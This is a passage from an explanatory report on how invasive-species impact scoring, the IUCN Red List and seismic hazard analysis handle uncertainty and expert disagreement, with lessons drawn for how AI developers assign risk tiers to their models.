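The objection is strongest against single figures given without any indication of uncertainty, which are common. Wilson and colleagues found that 21 of 28 sets of published results on the fairness of hiring tools gave no measure of variability. Even a careful range covers only the doubts that an evaluator could quantify, so EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* tells assessors to describe the remaining doubts separately. D might report a probability of 0.80 for tier 3 or higher but add that it assumes the testers got the model's best performance. If they didn't, the right figure could be higher, and D may have no good way to estimate by how much.

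## How does invasive species scoring handle disagreement?

Like AI evaluators, biologists who assess alien species must place very different cases on one ordered scale of harm, often with little evidence. Alien species are those that people have carried beyond their natural range. The international standard for assessing them is the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), run by IUCN, which also keeps the Red List. In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2020) defines five levels of harm.

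| Level | What the alien species has done to native species |
|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Negligible harm, with no loss of performance in individual animals or plants |
| Minor | Individuals do worse, for example by growing or breeding less, but no population has shrunk |
| Moderate | At least one local population has declined |
| Major | At least one local population has died out, but would return naturally if the alien species disappeared |
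| Massive | At least one local population has died out and would not return naturally |

Assessors also record the mechanism of harm, such as predation, competition, disease or interbreeding with native species. Most of the levels refer to events that a field biologist could in principle observe, which makes them easier to apply than an AI threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2. For the top two levels, IUCN counts a population as able to return "naturally" only if it could do so within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer.

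### The highest recorded harm

Assessors search the literature and give each report of harm its own level. The species then receives the highest level supported by at least one adequate study from anywhere outside its native range. If nine studies of a beetle find Minor harm and a tenth finds Massive harm, the beetle is rated Massive. Conflicting results from different places therefore don't count as disagreement, because only the worst case determines the species' level.

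IUCN forbids assessors to extrapolate, for example by assuming that a declining population will die out or that harm on one island will recur on another. If the evidence is inadequate, they classify the species as Data Deficient rather than Minimal Concern, which requires evidence that the species does little harm.

The assessor also gives each report a confidence score of high, medium or low, based on whether something else could have caused the harm, whether the study could have detected a higher or lower level, how good the data are, whether the study covered a suitable area and period, and whether the evidence is consistent. High confidence means roughly a 90% chance that the level is correct, medium 65–75% and low about 35%. IUCN calls these numbers arbitrary but indicative, but they are still more informative than a phrase like "some uncertainty".

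IUCN also suggests a way to turn the score into a probability for each level. The assessor takes a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and divides its range into five equal parts, one for each level. The assessor then takes the height of the curve at the middle of each part and scales the five heights to add up to 1, which gives the probabilities. For a Moderate rating with low confidence, a symmetrical curve with IUCN's suggested variance gives about 36% for Moderate, 26% each for Minor and Major, and 6% each for Minimal Concern and Massive. The chance of Major harm or worse is about 32%.

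If several assessors assessing a species cannot reach consensus, the majority decides. At least one independent reviewer then checks the result. IUCN requires assessors to publish their reasons and their confidence, but its list of required documents does not include the minority's view.

### Two assessors and a hundred insects

In *Options for reducing uncertainty in impact classification for alien species*, Clarke, Palmer and colleagues (2021) tested how often two people following this procedure would reach the same answer. They used 100 alien insects and an earlier version of the guidelines. The assessors practised together on a few cases, and then two of them assessed each species separately.

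The assessors chose the same level for only 34 of the 100 species, and they agreed on the mechanism for 44% and on the confidence score for 32%. Clarke and colleagues had picked insects that many sources described as harmful, so these species should have had more evidence than most. Agreement might be lower for obscure species, but it could also be higher, because more of them might be rated Data Deficient, the category on which the assessors agreed most often.

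Before the second round, the researchers clarified the guidelines where people had misunderstood them and showed each assessor the other's work. Assessors could then revise or keep their answers, but had to justify either choice. Agreement rose to 70% on the level and 65% on the mechanism. Of the 30 remaining disagreements about the level, 22 were between neighbouring categories. In two, one assessor chose Minor and the other Major. In the other six, one assessor gave a level while the other thought there was too little evidence or that the species had no alien population.

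The improvement is large, but the assessors received clearer instructions and their partner's answers at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects. Some assessors may have found evidence they had missed, and others may have deferred to a colleague. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared answer was right.

Clarke and colleagues listed 12 possible causes of disagreement in advance, and 11 of them occurred. The most common was that assessors had used different literature. A search for a well-known insect could return around 14,000 results, so assessors could easily miss an important one. One assessor of the shot-hole borer had accidentally used evidence about a different beetle. Giving assessors the same set of documents would remove many such disagreements without anyone having to change their judgement.

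It would not have helped with the Mediterranean pine beetle, which one assessor still rated Data Deficient and the other Massive after the second round. The beetle kills conifers, but all the evidence of harm outside its native range came from managed plantations. The assessors disagreed about whether damage there counts as damage to the native environment, which is a case of linguistic uncertainty.

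Expertise also caused disagreement. Assessors who knew a species well sometimes went beyond the published evidence, as happened with the hemlock woolly adelgid, a sap-sucking insect. Their extra knowledge may have been correct, but a colleague who followed the rules strictly would reach a different level. Clarke and colleagues recommend that assessors record the expert's opinion next to the evidence-based result and state why they stopped at a given level. A species can be rated Minor because researchers looked for a population decline and found none, or because nobody looked. AI developers could likewise distinguish a model that was tested for a dangerous capability and didn't show it from one that was never tested.

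Clarke and colleagues found no correlation in either round between the assessors' average confidence in their ratings of a species and how far apart the levels they assigned were. Two assessors can each be confident in different answers, so one assessor's "high confidence" is poor evidence that a second would agree.

### What confidence scores miss

*Understanding uncertainty in the Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (ICAT) assessments* (Probert, Volery and colleagues, 2020) identifies three biases that an individual report's confidence score does not capture because they arise outside the report. The first is in the existing data, since wealthy regions fund more research and newly arrived species have had little time to be studied. The second arises when assessors collect the data, because they search differently and may not read the local language. The third arises because assessors interpret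 the criteria differently.

Scoring a species by its highest recorded harm makes the first two biases worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a species causes Major harm at one in ten of the places it invades, and that each study covers one place chosen at random. Three studies would have a 27% chance of finding that harm, and twenty would have an 88% chance. If two species are equally harmful, the better-studied one therefore tends to look more dangerous. Mistakes accumulate in the same way. If each study had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting Major harm, twenty studies would produce at least one false report 64% of the time. Assessors can lower the species' level, but only if they discover the error.

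Probert and colleagues also point out that uncertainty is often one-sided. Researchers might show convincingly that an alien ant stresses native lizards but never count the lizards. The harm is then at least Minor, and could be Moderate or worse. A low confidence score would not show that the uncertainty is all on the upper side, and the symmetrical curve described above would wrongly assign some probability to Minimal Concern.

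Even careful assessors might get different results from a different scoring system. *Assessing the assessments*, by Turbé, Strubbe and colleagues, compared EICAT with three other protocols at a two-day workshop in 2015, where sixteen experts scored the harm done in Europe by ring-necked and monk parakeets. The protocols gave consistent results when the most severe impact determined the score. Averaging a species' impacts gave more nuanced information, but the result depended more on the protocol. This supports using the highest impact when regulators want different schemes to agree, although two parakeets are a narrow basis for a general rule. Using the maximum also ignores most of an expert's answers, which leaves fewer places for protocols to differ.

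On the second day, the experts discussed the evidence on the ring-necked parakeet and voted again, anonymously, on two of the protocols. Discussion reduced disagreement, but Turbé and colleagues counted two-thirds support as consensus, so up to five of 16 voters could still have disagreed with a consensus answer. Anonymous voting protects people from pressure while they vote, but outsiders can learn how many dissented only if someone publishes the count.

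### Where to release the Guam kingfisher

When conservationists began comparing release sites for the Guam kingfisher, or sihek, in 2019, the bird survived only in captivity. Brown tree snakes, which people had accidentally brought to Guam, had wiped out the wild population, and the captive birds descended from 16 individuals. The snakes were still on Guam, so the conservationists considered releasing the sihek on other Pacific islands, where it would be an alien species. They needed to know how much it might harm the native wildlife.

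EICAT was designed to score harm that has already happened. In *Assessing invasion risks using EICAT-based expert elicitation*, Vernet, Trask and colleagues (2024) kept its five levels but asked experts to predict future harm. Of the 40 people they invited, 21 took part. The study covered four mechanisms: competition, predation, interbreeding and disease. The candidate sites were Palmyra Atoll, Yap, Chuuk, Kosrae and Tinian. Each expert assessed only the mechanisms they knew about, so each mechanism had five to eight assessments.

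The experts received background information on the bird, the sites and the species it might affect. For each site, they gave the five levels probabilities that added up to 1 and justified them in writing. They also rated their confidence in their knowledge from 0% to 100%. The researchers did not try to make the experts agree, because they thought discussion could reward the most powerful or overconfident people in the group.

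Vernet and colleagues combined the answers in three ways.

1. **Equal votes.** Each expert got 100 votes. The researchers drew the votes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1, based on the expert's own figures. They then put everyone's votes together.
2. **Votes weighted by confidence.** The total number of votes stayed the same, but more confident experts got more of them.
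3. **A consensus estimate.** The researchers again gave confident experts more votes, but used Bayesian statistics to estimate a single set of average probabilities for the whole group.

In the second method, expert *e* gets

*v*ₑ = *E* × *V* × *c*ₑ / (*c*₁ + … + *c*_E)

votes, where *E* is the number of experts, *V* is the number of votes each would get under equal weighting and *c*ₑ is the expert's stated confidence. Four experts with confidences of 100, 80, 60 and 40 would share 400 votes as 143, 114, 86 and 57. The most confident expert would have two and a half times as much influence as the least confident one.

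Predation was the greatest concern. The group's mean probability of Massive harm from predation was 0.03 on Palmyra and 0.22 on Yap, where the sihek might eat small native songbirds. Moderate was still the most likely level at every site, so reporting only that level would have made Palmyra and Yap look the same, even though the estimated chance of an irreversible local extinction was about seven times as high on Yap.

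The experts also split into two groups over the less severe levels of predation. Some gave Minor or Moderate harm a probability of around 0.15, and others around 0.5. The average falls between the two and may match nobody's opinion. Vernet and colleagues saw the split only because they plotted the full spread of answers as well as the mean.

The experts disagreed least about disease. Interbreeding was a serious possibility only on Tinian, which has a closely related kingfisher. The group gave Moderate harm from interbreeding a probability of 0.17 there, and Major harm 0.05. At the other sites, it gave Minimal harm a probability of 0.93.

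Weighting by confidence made little difference overall and did not change the ranking of sites for competition. On Palmyra, however, it raised the probability of Minimal harm from competition, because the experts who expected less harm were more confident. Nobody knows whether they were also more accurate. Vernet and colleagues warn that the method may give overconfident experts too much weight, and they recommend comparing weighted and unweighted results. The same comparison would be important for AI, where a developer's own staff may be the most confident evaluators and also expect the least danger.

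The consensus method gave the same averages as the second method but much narrower ranges, which the researchers thought might be misleading. In an invented example, eight experts are each 70% confident, so the method gives each of them 70 votes. Four put the probability of Moderate harm at 0.15 and four at 0.50, for an average of 0.325. If the method treats the 560 votes as independent observations, the 95% range for the average is only about 0.29 to 0.36, which includes none of the experts' estimates. The range describes how precisely the method has calculated the group's average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about what the bird will do.

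In a small group, one expert's estimate can also change the mean substantially. If one of eight experts had raised their estimate of Massive harm on Palmyra by 0.22, the mean would have nearly doubled, from 0.03 to almost 0.06. Palmyra would still have looked much safer than Yap. The study is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the sites than for the exact risk at any of them. The team used the ranking to choose Palmyra for more detailed study of predation, competition and disease before anyone decided on a release.

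### Norway's middle half

Norway routinely predicts harm from alien species. The Norwegian Biodiversity Information Centre's *Guidelines for the Generic Ecological Impact Assessment of Alien Species* (2022) cover species already in the country and "door knockers" that may arrive soon. Assessors score each species from 1 to 4 on both its ability to invade and its ecological effect. For the effect, they look at least 50 years ahead. The two scores together determine which of five impact categories the species belongs to.

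The thresholds are numerical where possible. For example, a species that spreads by 50 to 160 metres a year gets a 2 for speed, and one that spreads by 160 to 500 metres gets a 3. Assessors report a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value half the time. A species estimated to spread by 100 metres a year, give or take 40, clearly scores 2. If the estimate is 150, give or take 20, the range crosses the threshold and the assessor reports 3 as a possibility. The Norwegian Biodiversity Information Centre uses 50% ranges because experts find it extremely difficult to give reliable 95% ranges.

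Some criteria have no continuous scale, so assessors choose the most likely score. They add a neighbouring score if there is at least a 25% chance that the truth lies at that score or beyond. Applied to the invented panel of AI evaluators, this rule gives the following reports:

| Evaluator | Most likely tier | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | – |
| D | 3 | – |
| E | 3 | 2 |

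These reports take little more work than labels, and they show that A and B are less sure of tier 2 than C is. But they leave out D's 20% chance of tier 4, because the centre tells assessors to discount the top and bottom quarters of the distribution and not to base an assessment on improbable consequences, even very large ones. That may be reasonable for an agency that has to rank many species and doesn't want to raise the alarm about all of them. It is a poor rule for AI tiers, because most of the expected harm could lie in the top quarter, which assessors would ignore.

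### Recorded harm and predicted harm

EICAT's central rule does not carry over to AI, because IUCN classifies harm that has already happened, while AI developers mostly try to predict it. Under IUCN's ban on extrapolation, a new model would be rated Data Deficient for biological weapons until somebody had used it to make one. Biologists can often learn from a species' earlier invasions elsewhere, but a model's first catastrophe might be the one its tier was supposed to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore sometimes treated missing evidence as a reason to choose the higher tier. EICAT's approach could still be useful for a separate record of actual AI incidents, which evaluators could compare with their predictions.

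The kingfisher study is a closer match, since it also used a small group of experts to predict harm that nobody could safely test. But its experts had an easier task because they were comparing sites. An expert who overestimates predation everywhere can still correctly rank Palmyra below Yap. The same bias in an AI evaluator will put some models in the wrong tier, since a tier depends on the absolute level of danger.

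Clarke and colleagues' two rounds would be simple to copy. Two teams could assess a model from the same evidence, record their answers separately, read each other's reasoning and then revise if they wished. Publishing both rounds would show how much the discussion had changed their answers. Unlike this design, Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 gave only the employees whose answers implied more risk a chance to reconsider.

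The problem with using the highest recorded harm also arises in AI testing. Anthropic counted the best scores from several versions of Opus 4.6, which is a sensible precaution. But a developer that tests fewer versions, or gives them less computing power, will tend to find a lower maximum. Readers need to know how thorough the testing was before they compare two models' results.

IUCN also lets anyone challenge a published classification on scientific or technical grounds. If informal talks fail, the challenger can file a petition. The two sides must then establish whether they are using the same data and whether they disagree about facts or about how to apply the criteria. If they can't agree within four months, both submit written arguments, and three members of the body that oversees EICAT rule on the dispute and publish their reasons. The formal process can take about ten months. Anthropic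 released Mythos 5.1 only three months after Mythos 5, so a similar process for AI would have to work much faster to affect a model while people were still using it.

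## How does the Red List of threatened species turn a range into one category?

IUCN's Red List of Threatened Species sorts species by their risk of extinction. By 2025, assessors had classified 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened, according to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026). EICAT assessors may not extrapolate, but IUCN encourages Red List assessors to estimate, infer and project when they lack direct counts, so the evidence on a species often fits more than one category. Assessors work out which categories fit, then choose one to publish based on an attitude to risk that IUCN has stated in advance.

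### Categories and criteria

From lowest to highest risk, the categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. There are also two categories outside this order: Data Deficient, for species with too little information to judge, and Not Evaluated. Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered species count as threatened. IUCN (2012) defines these three levels by five criteria in *IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria*. The main thresholds are:

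| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% or more | 50% or more | 80% or more |
| B. Small geographic range | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
| C. Small and declining population | Under 10,000 mature individuals | Under 2,500 | Under 250 |
| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 mature individuals | Under 250 | Under 50 |
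| E. Calculated chance of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in ten years or three generations |

Some criteria have further conditions. Under criterion B, a species with a small range must also meet two of these three: it is severely fragmented or lives in very few places, it is declining, and its numbers or range fluctuate wildly.

A species needs to meet only one criterion to qualify for a category, and if several criteria give different categories, it is placed in the highest. In its *Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria*, IUCN (2024) compares this to an emergency doctor who attends to a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging it with the healthy signs. IUCN accepts that the thresholds are subjective. It chose them so that each category would contain a useful share of species and assessors could realistically measure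 the quantities.

The criteria also differ in the quality of evidence they require. A suspected decline, based for instance on habitat loss, is enough for criterion A, but criterion D requires at least an estimate of the number of mature individuals. AI developers could similarly specify which thresholds they will judge on staff impressions and which require test results.

### From measurements to a range of categories

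Assessors first give each quantity a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The range can come from a statistical interval, one expert's opinion or a group's consensus, but assessors must justify how they set it. A module in IUCN's database applies the criteria to these ranges, using a method that Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues published in 2000 in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*. The method leaves the rules and thresholds unchanged.

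It represents each uncertain quantity as a *fuzzy number*. A fuzzy number is a stack of ranges, with the full plausible range at the bottom and the best estimate at the top. If the best estimate is a single value and the ranges narrow steadily, the stack forms a triangle. Fuzzy arithmetic repeats a calculation at each level of the stack to find the lowest and highest possible results.

Suppose assessors want to know how many mature individuals, meaning animals able to reproduce, there are in an invented species of deer. One formula in the guidelines is

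*N* = *d* × *A* × *p*,

where *d* is the population density, *A* is the area and *p* is the proportion of animals that are mature.

| | Lowest plausible | Best estimate | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer per km² | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Area in km² | 250 | 300 | 400 |
| Proportion mature | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mature individuals | 150 | 300 | 600 |

Under criterion D, the best estimate of 300 makes the deer Vulnerable, but the full range of 150 to 600 covers both Endangered and Vulnerable. The assessors know the population only to within a factor of four, yet they can rule out Critically Endangered, because 150 is well above the limit of 50. They can also rule out any category less severe than Vulnerable, because 600 is under 1,000.

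The range is wide because the calculation allows all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each quantity independently had a 5% chance of being at or below its lowest plausible value, the chance of all three being that low would be 1 in 8,000. IUCN warns against worst-case reasoning, but multiplying several lower bounds can have much the same effect.

### Dispute tolerance and risk tolerance

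*Dispute tolerance* is how readily assessors leave out extreme estimates. At 0, they keep the whole range. A higher setting may be reasonable if an extreme figure reflects someone's bias, but it can hide real uncertainty. If the deer's fuzzy number is a triangle, cutting it two-thirds of the way up leaves a range of 250 to 400, which removes Endangered from the results even though nobody has learned anything new about the deer. IUCN recommends a low dispute tolerance, in most cases as low as 0.

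Leaving out extremes would have a similar effect on the invented panel of AI evaluators. Without C and D, who gave the lowest and highest figures, the panel's probabilities for tier 3 or higher would run from 0.30 to 0.65 instead of 0.20 to 0.80.

*Risk tolerance* is how much evidence of danger assessors require before they assign a higher category. Assessors with a low risk tolerance, which IUCN calls a precautionary attitude, list a species as threatened unless it is very unlikely to be. Assessors with a high risk tolerance, which it calls an evidentiary attitude, list a species as threatened only on strong evidence. IUCN asks for a "precautionary but realistic" attitude and suggests a value between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the middle of the scale.

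A simplified calculation shows how this setting can decide the deer's category. Let a risk tolerance of 0 mean using the lowest plausible population, 0.5 the best estimate and 1 the highest plausible population. For a risk tolerance *r* of up to 0.5, the population to compare with the thresholds is then

*N*(*r*) = 150 + (300 − 150) × *r* / 0.5.

| Risk tolerance | Population used | Category |
|---|---|---|
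| 0 | 150 | Endangered |
| 0.20 | 210 | Endangered |
| 0.40 | 270 | Vulnerable |
| 0.49 | 297 | Vulnerable |
| 1 | 600 | Vulnerable |

The category changes at a risk tolerance of one-third, so the deer is Vulnerable at both ends of IUCN's suggested band. But IUCN writes that when plausible values span two threatened categories, a precautionary approach would favour the higher one. Elsewhere, it suggests using a plausible lower bound for population size instead of the best estimate. Following either suggestion would make the deer Endangered. Two careful assessors with the same data could therefore follow different parts of IUCN's advice and publish different categories.

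Risk tolerances within the suggested band can also give different categories. If the best estimate were 260 and the lower bound still 150, the deer would be Endangered at a risk tolerance of 0.40, where the population used would be 238, and Vulnerable at 0.49, where it would be about 258.

### Why the global list uses one setting

IUCN wants a single risk tolerance for the whole global list so that categories mean the same thing for every species. The tolerance must not depend on a species' ecological or economic importance, its chances of recovery or the cost of saving it. If assessors were more cautious about pandas than about beetles, they could list a panda as Endangered and a beetle as Vulnerable on the same evidence of risk. Conservationists can consider a species' importance later, when they decide where to spend money. National agencies may choose other tolerances for their own lists,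 because attitudes to risk depend on values.

When a species changes category, assessors must record the reason, which may be a real change in the species' situation, better data, new criteria or a different attitude to risk. A species moves to a higher category without delay, but it normally moves to a lower one only after failing to meet the higher category's criteria for at least five years. Assessors can correct a mistaken listing immediately.

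Similar records would make changes in AI tiers easier to interpret. Without them, a reader could wrongly conclude that products that left the EU's high-risk category under the Digital Omnibus had become safer.

### Ranges that skip a category

Sometimes the plausible categories are not adjacent. Suppose a species has a range small enough for Endangered under criterion B and meets one of the additional conditions, but assessors don't know whether it meets a second. If it does, it is Endangered, but otherwise it fails criterion B at every threatened level and may be only Near Threatened. Assessors record the range of categories as Endangered to Near Threatened, then choose the most plausible one and give their reasons.

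IUCN allows assessors to choose Vulnerable, the category in between. That may be a reasonable compromise on caution, but it would describe neither possibility well. An AI developer would have the same problem if a model belonged in tier 4 on one reading of a threshold and tier 2 on another. Tier 3 safeguards might be inadequate if the first reading was right and unnecessary if the second was.

Assessors can also use Near Threatened to express doubt. They can place a species there if Least Concern and Vulnerable are equally plausible, or if their best estimate is 2,000 mature individuals but they can't rule out 1,000. In this respect, the category resembles Google DeepMind's alert threshold.

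### Data Deficient

If every category from Least Concern to Critically Endangered is equally plausible, the species is Data Deficient. IUCN discourages free use of this category. Assessors can often infer that a little-known species is threatened if, for example, its only known habitat is disappearing.

Two species with almost no recorded sightings can fall into different categories, depending on how hard people have looked for them. A species known only from the place where scientists first found it is Data Deficient if there is no information about its current status or threats. It is Critically Endangered if people have searched there and in enough other likely places, and estimate that no more than 50 mature individuals remain.

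A species listed as *Data Deficient* may turn out to be threatened. The red-crested tree rat was in this category before one appeared at a Colombian ecolodge in 2011. After that sighting, IUCN listed it as Critically Endangered (Undark, 2016). IUCN tells users not to treat Data Deficient species as non-threatened, and says it may be appropriate to give them as much attention as threatened ones. The equivalent for an untested AI model would be to apply a higher tier's safeguards until somebody had tested it.

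When *Prioritizing the Reassessment of Data-deficient Species on the IUCN Red List* was published, 14% of the species on the list were Data Deficient. Akçakaya and colleagues report in their 2026 review that the share has been falling for a decade, probably because of better data and clearer guidance.

### What readers of the list can see

The Red List shows one category for each species and the criteria it met. IUCN acknowledges that this hides how uncertain the assessment was. Assessors are supposed to give the full range of plausible categories, and their attitudes to risk and uncertainty, in the accompanying documentation. Only a reader who opened that documentation would learn that the invented deer might be Endangered.

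This depends on assessors recording their doubts. According to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), the database's uncertainty module was optional, although Reşit Akçakaya, who led the work on the method, was trying to make it compulsory. Academics argued about whether to use 90% or 95% intervals, but almost no species had enough data to calculate either. Some assessors preferred not to think about uncertainty. When they used a related method to judge whether a species was extinct, assessors seemed to give narrower ranges than was prudent.

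### Probabilities instead of fuzzy numbers

The deer's fuzzy number does not give the probability that the population is below 250. Some researchers have preferred methods that do. In *The treatment of uncertainty and the structure of the IUCN threatened species categories*, Colyvan, Burgman and colleagues (1999) used a judgement that an Australian herb, *Gentiana wingecarribiensis*, had a 20% chance of having declined by more than 80% and a 35% chance of having declined by 50% to 80%. No single category had a probability above one-half, but the chance of a decline of at least 50% was 55%, which was enough to call the plant Endangered. The probabilities can be added because any species that meets the threshold for Critically Endangered also meets the one for Endangered.

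In 2010, Newton proposed classifying species with a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the things it depends on. For some species with uncertain data, the network and the fuzzy method gave different categories. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2012) replied in *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* that the fuzzy results were consistent with IUCN's criteria and guidelines. They thought Bayesian networks might still be useful, but only if assessors had an explicit and objective way to turn uncertain data into probabilities. The reply's six authors had all created the fuzzy method, so they were defending their own work.

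Their objection is persuasive when there is little data. Treating the deer's range as a triangular probability distribution gives a 15% chance that there are fewer than 250 mature individuals. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same middle value and 90% of its probability between 150 and 600, gives 33%. The assessors' three figures don't show which curve is right, so if a rule listed the deer as Endangered when this chance exceeded 25%, the listing would depend on which shape was assumed.

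The objection is weaker when researchers have detailed records. *Quantifying Conservation Concern* describes a Bayesian method that uses territory maps and ringing data on the lapwing, a wading bird, to calculate how strongly the evidence supports each category. AI evaluators rarely have such data, but they can state their own probabilities, as the invented panel does. These would be subjective, but readers could see them and ask for the reasons behind them.

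### When the definitions are unclear

Neither method can settle what the words in the criteria mean. In *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency*, Hayward, Child and colleagues (2015) argued that experts from different regions could interpret the Red List guidelines differently even when they had enough information. Some differences came from assessors' experience with the system, and others from their values or agendas. Problems included whether to count animals in fenced reserves that need intensive management, and whether to count populations that people had introduced outside a species' original range.

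Suppose surveyors have counted exactly 300 mature deer, 100 of them in fenced reserves. An assessor who includes the fenced deer lists the species as Vulnerable, while one who excludes them gets 200 and lists it as Endangered. A narrow plausible range around either total would give false reassurance, because it would leave out the disagreement over which deer to count.

Hayward and colleagues wanted numerical rules for these cases, compulsory online training and published examples of difficult assessments. For species that people trade or use, they also wanted assessments to represent all dissenting views. IUCN's 2024 guidelines have rules for both managed and introduced populations. A managed population doesn't count as wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive help, such as people providing most of its food. An introduced population can count if, among other conditions,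 at least five years have passed since its introduction and it lives near the natural range, though assessors still have to decide what "near" means.

Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, who distinguished epistemic from linguistic uncertainty, argued in *A Proposal for Fuzzy IUCN Categories and Criteria* that terms such as "endangered" are inherently vague. They proposed fuzzy categories, to which a species could belong by degree. This would avoid a sudden change of category between 249 and 250 animals, but an official applying a rule to Endangered species would still need a cut-off.

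### A published attitude to risk for AI

Red List assessors supply the evidence and interpret it using an attitude to risk set by IUCN. AI developers normally supply both, often in the same determination. Anthropic's burden of proof for Mythos 5 was different at CB-1 and CB-2, but readers had to work that out. If Anthropic had published a risk tolerance for each threshold before testing, readers could have checked whether it had applied the same standard to every model.

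The invented panel shows how much a stated attitude can matter. Suppose each evaluator must choose the highest tier that the system has at least a 50% chance of reaching. A, B and C choose tier 2, and D and E choose tier 3. If the required chance falls to 40%, B also chooses tier 3, and the majority shifts to tier 3 without any new evidence. A probability cut-off has the same purpose as the Red List's risk tolerance, though the two are not the same.

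IUCN's decision to ignore consequences when assigning categories would be harder to copy. IUCN's *Guidelines for Appropriate Uses of Red List Data* lists automatically tying a law to a category as an inappropriate use. A ban on all trade in threatened species, for example, could harm people's livelihoods and even some of the species. But AI tiers exist to trigger safeguards, so the decision has to account for the consequences of a wrong tier. The rule's level of caution could vary by threshold, and a higher threshold might deserve a lower risk tolerance because missing a catastrophe would do so much harm. The developer would still have to choose those settings before seeing a model's results, and apply the same ones to its own models and any competitors' models it assessed.

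Even with a fixed risk tolerance, a developer could adjust the estimates. If the deer's assessors raised the lower bound from 150 to 250, Endangered would drop out of the range of possible categories at any risk tolerance. An AI company that wanted a lower tier could likewise report a narrower range for what its model can do, so outsiders would need to check the range as well as the risk tolerance.

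## How does seismic hazard analysis keep expert disagreement in the result?

Seismic hazard analysts keep expert disagreement in the calculation, whereas Red List assessors choose one category and record their doubts in supporting documents. Before engineers design a nuclear plant or a dam, they need to know how hard the ground could shake at the site. Experts often disagree about where earthquakes will start, how often they will happen and how strong the shaking will be when it reaches the site. Analysts give each defensible view a weight, calculate the hazard under each one, and report the spread of results along with a central figure.

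### The hazard curve

*Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (PSHA) covers every earthquake that could affect a site. Its aim, according to Baker's *Intro to PSHA* (2015), is to quantify the uncertainty about the location, size and shaking of future earthquakes. An older method, deterministic analysis, estimates how hard one large earthquake would shake the site, usually without accounting for how often such earthquakes happen. The engineer Allin Cornell set out PSHA in 1968, and according to Bradley, in 1970 Mexico had the first national hazard maps based directly on it.

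The calculation has four steps:

1. List the faults and areas where earthquakes could start.
2. Estimate how often each one produces earthquakes of each size.
3. For each kind of earthquake, estimate the chance that it would shake the site harder than a chosen level.
4. Multiply each kind's yearly rate by that chance, and add up the results.

In symbols,

*λ*(*x*) = *ν*₁ × P₁(*X* > *x*) + *ν*₂ × P₂(*X* > *x*) + …,

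where *λ*(*x*) is the yearly rate of shaking harder than *x*, *ν*₁ is the yearly rate of one kind of earthquake (a given size in a given place), and P₁(*X* > *x*) is the chance that an earthquake of that kind shakes the site harder than *x*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a nearby fault produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once in 500 years, with a 10% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.3g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). A more distant fault produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once in 200 years, with a 2% chance of exceeding 0.3g at the site. The total rate of exceeding 0.3g is (0.002 × 0.10) + (0.005 × 0.02) = 0.0003 a year, or about once in 3,300 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a *hazard curve*, which shows the yearly rate of exceeding each level.

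If earthquakes happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of exceeding the level at least once in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Engineers often design for shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. This corresponds to a rate, *λ*, of about 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,475 years (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014, *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*).

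### Two studies of the same power stations

In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a major earthquake like the one at Charleston in 1886 might strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each studied the hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. A US National Research Council panel reported in 1997 that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, often by a large factor.

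Part of the gap came from averaging, because the mean of estimates that span several powers of ten depends mostly on the largest ones. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports Cornell's finding that the two studies had broadly similar medians and that Livermore's wider ranges had pushed up its means. But Livermore's median was also well above the institute's at two of the three sites the council's panel used as examples, so wider ranges can't explain the whole gap.

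Livermore's researchers first found that the studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and models of ground motion, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil. This explained why the results differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. The researchers later traced the problem to how the studies had obtained their experts' judgements. Once they accounted for this, the gap between the results shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

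### The SSHAC process

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidelines in 1997. Committee members Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues summarised them in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998). They criticised earlier studies for giving experts too little time face to face and for leaving some unsure whether to defend their own models or judge everyone's.

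The committee separated three roles. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, often their own. An *evaluator* impartially weighs all the models and data. An *integrator* combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. Experts can change roles, but everyone has to know which role each expert has at the time.

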